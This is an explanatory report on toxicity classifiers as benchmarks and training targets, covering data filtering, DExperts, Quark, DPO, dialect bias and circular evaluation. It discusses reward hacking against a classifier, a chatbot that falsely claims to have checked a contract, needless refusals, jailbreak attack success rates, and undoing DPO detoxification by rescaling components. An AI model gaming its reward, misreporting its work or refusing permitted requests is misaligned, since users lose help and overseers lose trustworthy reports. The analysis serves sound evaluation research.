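The team compared metrics by running every reply through the classifiers from four benchmarks. Perspective and ToxiGen's classifier had a kappa of 0.33 on replies to the RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective had a kappa of only 0.02 with the classifier from HarmBench, a test of whether models carry out harmful requests. The classifiers measure different things, so the low agreement is less alarming than it looks. For example, polite instructions for making a weapon should pass Perspective and fail HarmBench. But a developer who calls a model "safe" based on only one of these tests leaves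 out most of what the other measures.

### What developers report in 2026

In 2023 Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman listed Anthropic among the companies that evaluated their models with Perspective. Toxicity scores no longer appear in the main safety results of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The harmlessness summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports how often single replies were harmless and how often the model refused harmless requests, but does not mention toxicity scores. It also covers longer conversations on subjects such as biological weapons and surveillance, and tests on child safety, mental health, elections and political even-handedness. Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower rate of harmless replies than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, a weakness that a toxicity score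 would probably not detect.

The standard tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly cover its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for the 5.2 models again has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness. Anthropic's cards are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google include in theirs, but independent comparisons of all three companies have moved in the same direction.

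HELM's later safety suite, which Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced, has five tests and no toxicity score. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam test responses to harmful requests, BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published the results for leading models as of November 2025:

| Model | Average of the five tests | HarmBench alone |
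|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Without HarmBench, all six models average between 0.95 and 0.98, so HarmBench accounts for most of the differences in their scores. HELM's version is also easier than the original. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM makes each harmful request directly, while the original test disguises requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier. Stanford AIMS lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The same limitation affects AILuminate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse when users tried to get around its safeguards.

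Toxicity scores probably lost prominence partly because developers have little reason to publish results from a test on which most models do well. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that most current models had low toxicity scores, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones.

Academic researchers still use the original method. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests, includes the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scores the continuations with Perspective. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses both original metrics. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 98.8% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 62.8% for the version trained to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the figures were 20.3% and 2.6%.

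The 62.8% seems to conflict with Gugg and colleagues' finding that, on the original task, no chat model gave toxic replies to more than 5.9% of toxic prompts. Much of the difference could come from the metric. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 3.9% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce a toxicity probability of 63% over 25 attempts. The studies also used different models and prompts, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the number of attempts.

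### What a reproducible result must state

A metric's name may not be enough to identify it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* describes toxicity probability as an average score expressed as a percentage, and reports 98.8% for the base model on toxic prompts. That figure cannot be the average of all scores, because the average of the highest scores was only 0.84. It is presumably the original metric. The paper that introduced that metric has a smaller inconsistency. Its text counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but Pozzobon and colleagues point out that its code requires a higher score. Publishing the formula and the code that implements it would settle such questions.

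Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for any tool that replaces Perspective, five technical and five about governance. The right-hand column of the table lists these requirements, adapted to a single published result.

| Requirement for the tool | What the result should state |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Versions of the model, prompts, metric and classifier, and the date of scoring |
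| Validity | What the score measures, the threshold, and the kinds of text on which someone has checked it |
| Context | Whether the classifier received the prompt and any earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | How much human raters disagree about such texts |
| Multiple languages | A separate result and error rate for each language |
| Independence | Whether the same classifier helped to filter the model's training data or train the model |
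| Transparency | Where to find the classifier, its training labels and the raters' instructions |
| Legitimacy | Who defined toxicity, and which groups disagree with the labels |
| Accountability | Errors that outside audits have found, and what the maintainers did about them |
| Sustainability | How to repeat the test if the provider withdraws the service |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for instance, offers its current model as "omni-moderation-latest", a name OpenAI can keep even when it changes the model. Retraining is reasonable because new slurs and coded insults appear all the time, but a tool with numbered versions can be updated while old results remain repeatable. The team cites the example of EleutherAI's evaluation software, whose contributors give a test a new version number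 whenever a change affects the results.

A toxicity result also depends on settings that are specific to language models. These include the number and maximum length of continuations, how much randomness the model used when choosing tokens, and any standing instructions it received. A short but adequate statement for a hypothetical model might read:

"Model M, version 2, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts that were non-toxic by their 2020 scores. It used a temperature of 0.7 and no system prompt. For 40 prompts (4.0%; 95% confidence interval 3.0–5.4%), Detoxify 'unbiased', version X from Unitary's library, scored at least one continuation 0.5 or higher. The classifier did not receive the prompts."

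Pozzobon and colleagues also advise researchers to publish model outputs along with their scores. If a benchmark keeps adding models, they recommend that its maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts each time they add one. If those scores have changed, the maintainers have to rescore the outputs of every earlier model too. Published outputs will matter more after Perspective's closure, because researchers will be able to compare old and new models only by scoring the outputs of both with another classifier.

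Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores can help with that transition. It includes about 198,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts and 847,000 from PolygloToxicityPrompts. Each record has scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. It also has the time of scoring, because Perspective's developers never disclosed which version of the model was in use. Someone switching to Detoxify could score the same texts and measure how often one classifier gives a score above 0.5 and the other a score below it.

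The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to download from the original datasets, some of which may since have lost posts. The scores show only how Perspective behaved between May and August 2026, not how the versions behind most published results behaved, and the archive cannot supply scores for a new model's outputs. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using it only for historical comparison and basing new evaluations on human labels where possible. Researchers who hold unscored outputs from older models can still score them with Perspective until 31 December 2026.

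## Using a toxicity score to filter data or train a model

Benchmarks use toxicity scores to grade finished models, but developers can also use the scores to change a model, a practice known as detoxification. They can remove high-scoring documents from its training data, steer its word choices as it generates text, or train it to produce text that scores low. In all three cases, the classifier's mistakes affect what the model can write as well as its grade.

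### Removing toxic documents before training

A filter scores each document in the training data and drops those above a threshold, so the model has fewer toxic examples to imitate. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers use simple filters that remove only a little harmful content, such as pages with explicit profanity. Classifiers can remove much more. Hartmann and colleagues note that Google and DeepMind have reported filtering data with Perspective, and that Cohere has used a related method.

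Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind measured the effect of filtering in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The last two columns show the toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt.

| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
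|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Even with the strictest filter, the model had a toxicity probability of 41% on toxic prompts. The filter also made the model about as poor at predicting web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the likely cause is that the filtered text was less varied.

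Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used higher thresholds and also tested whether models trained on filtered data could still recognise toxicity and answer ordinary questions. Each model received extra training on these tasks before it was tested. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
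|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The smaller changes in recognising toxicity are weak evidence, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on individual tests. The 5.2% drop is more convincing. Most of it comes from two sets of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, and on one of these the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

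The last row shows an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. It improved both recognition and question answering despite shrinking the dataset, so having less data probably doesn't fully explain the losses in the other rows. Toxicity filters can also remove good writing. In another collection, the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher predicted quality than those with low scores. Books may explain this, because they combine well-edited prose with swearing and sex.

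Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents might keep a novel and remove only its insults. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that token filtering suppressed an unwanted ability as well as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. However, they were removing medical knowledge, which may be easier than toxicity to locate in particular words.

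### Keeping some toxic data on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing toxic text from the training data can make a model harder to detoxify later. A language model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in the lists of numbers it computes for each text. If the data contains few examples of the concept, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs its other abilities.

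To test this, they trained models with one billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. They then steered the models' writing by shifting the activity of 30 internal components associated with toxicity. The table shows average Perspective scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the loss, which measures errors in predicting ordinary text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
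|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan data made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data had lower toxicity scores on both tests than the model trained without it, and almost the same loss. The strong settings are harder to compare because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. The two rows with losses of 2.85 and 2.88 give a fairer comparison, in which the 4chan model scored much lower on ToxiGen but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts.

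The benefit also appeared with DPO, a training method described below. After DPO, the average score on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the model trained only on C4 and 13.0 for the model trained on a mix with 10% 4chan data, with nearly equal losses. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller, and the benefits began to shrink when toxic data exceeded 10–15% of the mix.

These results apply to small models and to developers who control every later stage of training. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model without the steering gets the more toxic version. Exposure to a topic may not always be necessary for later control, since Rathi and Radford could still align models on the medical topics they had filtered out.

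### Steering the choice of words

In *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the main model stays as it is, and two helper models adjust its choice of each token. The team trained an "expert" on comments from Civil Comments that no rater had called toxic, and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half the raters had. The new probability of each possible next token is proportional to:

P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

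P is the main model's probability for that token, P⁺ is the expert's, and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. The strength, α, was 2 in the main experiments.

Suppose the text so far is "You are such a piece of", and the main model gives "work" and "trash" equal probabilities. The expert gives "work" twice the probability that the anti-expert does, and "trash" half. The formula multiplies the main model's probability for "work" by 2² = 4 and for "trash" by (1/2)² = 1/4, so the odds of "work" over "trash" rise from 1:1 to 16:1.

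The formula applies to harmless words too. If the anti-expert is twice as likely as the expert to use "gay" because its training comments contained the word more often, steering cuts the word's probability to a quarter of its original value before rescaling. The helper models avoid this only if they can use the surrounding words to distinguish harmless uses from toxic ones.

DExperts lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 52% to 13%. It worked about as well on a version of GPT-3, even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Even helper models trained on about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity substantially, so a developer could train a pair of them for a different definition of toxicity with little data.

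Crowd workers noticed a smaller improvement. When they compared single continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic. Part of the difference arises because the metric counts the worst of 25 continuations.

Welbl and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which the model writes up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier scores below 0.01. This lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 5%, and adding the strictest training filter lowered it to 1%.

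*UniDetox* (2025) reports that the effect of DExperts varied between later models. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer a model by looking for the internal components that cause toxic output and adjusting only those. They report up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than earlier methods, while keeping the text fluent.

### The cost for minority groups

Filtering and steering suppress whatever a classifier associates with toxicity, including some groups' names and dialects. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman warned Tech Brew that it is "easy to overdo it" when filtering, because mentions of the groups that abuse targets often appear in abusive text. A model trained on the remaining text may be unable to talk about those groups at all.

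In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on pairs of tweets. Each pair had one tweet in African American English and a version of it in an English closer to that of white Americans, so differences in subject cannot explain the results.

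Detoxification raised perplexity more for African American English, and for harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, than for harmless tweets in white-aligned English. With PPLM, a steering method that uses a toxicity classifier, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for the harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 for those mentioning identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of another method, GeDi.

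Crowd workers also compared continuations of 100 prompts. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text than GPT-2, but their continuations of African American English more often changed the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, which link both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. The switch from news comments to tweets probably explains some of the general loss of quality, but not why the loss was worse for one dialect.

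Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with filtered training data. Their original model predicted text about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. They found that removing harmful documents also reduced the representation of vulnerable groups in the data.

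Toxicity scores can hide or misstate these effects. After the strictest filter, the toxicity probability according to Perspective was 22% for prompts in African American English and 14% for prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who trusted Perspective might filter more strictly to close a gap that human raters did not find, which would further reduce the model's command of African American English.

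Even a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in how often a model writes about a group. Suppose an output filter blocks nine in ten texts about actresses. The model then produces such texts about a tenth as often, but its loss on a 100-token text about an actress rises by at most ln(10)/100, or 0.023 per token. Welbl and colleagues therefore recommend treating a large gap in loss as evidence of bias, but not treating a small gap as evidence of fairness.

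### Rewarding low scores

Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly, by making the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective as the reward for GPT-2 and repeated three steps:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, and Perspective scores each continuation.
2. A program sorts all the continuations by score into five equal groups and puts a marker for the group at the start of each text.
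3. The model trains on the marked texts, so it learns what kind of text follows each marker. A penalty keeps it close to the original GPT-2.

New continuations always start from the marker for the least toxic group, so the standard for that group rises with each round. The finished model uses the same marker.

The table compares Quark with other methods on non-toxic prompts. DAPT further trains the model on the least toxic web pages, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. The last two columns show how often people rated each text in a pair as less toxic.

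| Compared with Quark | Toxicity probability | Quark less toxic | Other less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 52% | 21% | 7% |
| DAPT | 36% | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 12% | 12% |

Quark's toxicity probability was 3.5%, a tenth of DAPT's, but people judged the two equally toxic. On a second set of prompts, from creative writing, they rated Quark less toxic than DAPT, by 16% to 10%.

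The human test was too coarse to confirm or refute a tenfold difference. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 36% over 25 attempts would mean that about 1.8% of DAPT's continuations were toxic, compared with 0.14% of Quark's, so few pairs would contain a continuation that Perspective would score as toxic. But people saw a difference in toxicity in 24% of the pairs. They were evidently responding to milder toxicity than the metric counts, and Quark had no advantage over DAPT in that milder range.

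### What preference training changes inside a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no score during training. It uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the preferred continuation's current probability divided by its probability when training began, and N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. σ is the sigmoid function and β is an adjustable setting. At the start, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the preferred continuation's probability and halving the rejected one's reduces the loss to 0.22.

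A toxicity classifier can still determine which text is preferred. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used 24,576 automatically generated pairs. The preferred text in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text was a continuation steered towards toxicity with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. Training GPT-2 on these pairs with DPO lowered its average Perspective score on especially provocative prompts from 0.45 to 0.21.

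The training changed very little inside GPT-2. Some of the model's components make rude words more likely when they are active. DPO left these components nearly unchanged, but its many tiny adjustments to earlier layers made them active less often. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the components ten times as sensitive, the average toxicity score returned to 0.46 and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters could do this, unlike users of a hosted chatbot.

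Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, studied four models, among them Llama 3.1 8B, and corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). The components that promote toxic words accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network, about half towards toxicity and half away from it, with a net reduction.

The correction concerns how DPO works and does not suggest that the ability to write toxic text disappears. However, the simple reversal is evidence only about one small model from 2019. A low score after training describes the model as released, so developers need to test it again after any further changes.

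### Why a target selects for the classifier's errors

Developers can lower a toxicity score by making a model less toxic or by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the general problem of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards through misleading patterns instead of doing what people want. This requires no intent on the model's part, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including toxic text that the classifier mistakes for harmless text.

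The table describes 1,000 outputs from a hypothetical model before and after training against a classifier. The classifier detects crude insults, misses veiled attacks and wrongly flags some harmless mentions of gay people.

| Type of output | Flagged? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | Yes | 100 | 2 |
| Veiled attacks | No | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless mentions of gay people | Yes | 20 | 4 |
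| Other harmless text | No | 860 | 974 |

Training reduces the flagged share by 95%, from 12% to 0.6%. The number of outputs that are actually toxic falls by 82%, from 120 to 22, and the classifier misses 20 of those 22. Four fifths of the harmless mentions also disappear. The flags become less reliable, with only two of six correct after training, compared with 100 of 120 before.

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate model continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. The more strongly a model had been detoxified, the fewer of these continuations the raters considered toxic, and after the strongest measures most of the high scores were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter.

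The same study also shows that optimising an imperfect score can help. Average human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores across nearly all the methods, and the first reductions mostly removed text that people also rated as toxic. Once scores were already low, Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether lowering them further would still reduce toxicity or only add side effects.

### When one tool filters the data and grades the model

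If the same classifier filters the training data and grades the finished model, the evaluation can miss errors the classifier made in filtering. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless posts in African American English. The filter removes those posts, so the model learns little of the dialect and rarely writes it. Perspective then gives the model's output low toxicity scores, partly because the dialect is missing. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and argue that the field came to define toxicity in practice as a score above one system's threshold.

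The same problem affects classifiers and reward training. Researchers trained classifiers on datasets labelled by Perspective, then tested them against Perspective. Quark used Perspective scores both as the reward and to measure its main result, though its human comparisons offered some independent evidence.

How circular an evaluation is depends on how much the training or filtering signal has in common with the score used to evaluate the model. Liu and colleagues trained the helper models in DExperts on human labels from Civil Comments, although Hartmann and colleagues list it among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, collected those labels, so the helper models and Perspective probably share a definition of toxicity and some weaknesses. Welbl and colleagues deliberately used a separate classifier to select outputs, but they had also trained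 it on Civil Comments. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation".

Switching to Detoxify, as Yang and colleagues did, makes a result less dependent on one program, but the result still depends on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, a detoxification study from January 2026, still measures success with Perspective. A more independent check would have people rate a random sample of outputs, including low-scoring ones, and would separately test whether the model can still discuss the groups and use the dialects that the classifier tends to flag.

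### Harm in polite language, deception and refusals

A model can have a very low toxicity score and still help people do harm. Li and colleagues attacked their models with 200 harmful requests, adding text that a program had optimised to make the models comply. The model with 10% 4chan data and strong steering had the lowest toxicity scores in the study, yet the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time. Without steering, the rate was 82%. But strong steering also made the model worse at ordinary text, and some attacks may have failed because its replies were less coherent.

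A chatbot can cause harm in ordinary use, without an attack and without rude words. It might politely tell a user to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, or falsely claim to have checked a contract. A toxicity classifier scores the reply without information about the correct dose or whether the chatbot checked the contract. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had no model that could recognise accurate information, and that she didn't believe one was possible.

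Training only for low toxicity also favours refusal. A model that answered every request with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would have a toxicity rate of zero. The risk of needless refusal is greatest for harmless requests that contain sensitive words. XSTest, part of HELM's safety suite, measures this with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. A model may also change the subject instead of openly refusing, as Xu and colleagues' detoxified models often did when a prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues also cite a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

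### The case for using the score

Speed is the main argument for automatic scores. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces 2.5 million continuations. People would need about 6,900 hours to judge them all once at ten seconds each, whereas Perspective, which responds in a tenth of a second, could score them in about 70 hours, even one at a time. Reinforcement learning needs new scores in every round, which would be impractical with human raters alone.

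Automatic scoring also reduces how much abuse people have to read. A classifier can search millions of outputs for the worst cases, so people need to read only a small sample. Welbl and colleagues let their raters switch to other work or leave the project, and some left.

The score is also good at finding gross failures. If an update causes a customer service chatbot to start insulting people, its toxicity rate will rise sharply, and the company can tell that something has gone wrong without a perfect definition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues accept automatic scores as a cheap first indication and for research on narrow methods of steering, but they insist that human judgement must define what counts as a benefit.

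Critics of toxicity as an alignment target object less to these uses than to treating a lower score as always better. Part of the disagreement is about whether a model should be able to understand language it should not produce. Welbl and colleagues consider it unsafe for a model to write reclaimed slurs, because a model belongs to no group that could reclaim them. But a model still needs to understand users who write in African American English. Filtering training data weakens a model's ability to understand the removed language as well as to produce it, so it is a poor tool for a developer who wants to restrict only the output.

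A developer can limit the damage by making toxicity a constraint instead of the goal. Suppose a user asks about the history of gay rights. A full answer scores 0.4 because it mentions gay people and quotes their opponents, while a refusal scores 0.02. If training only rewards low scores, the refusal earns more reward. If training penalises only scores above 0.8 and otherwise rewards helpfulness and accuracy, neither reply is penalised and the full answer earns more. Developers still need to check the threshold against human judgement, and a sufficiently biased classifier could score even the full answer above it.
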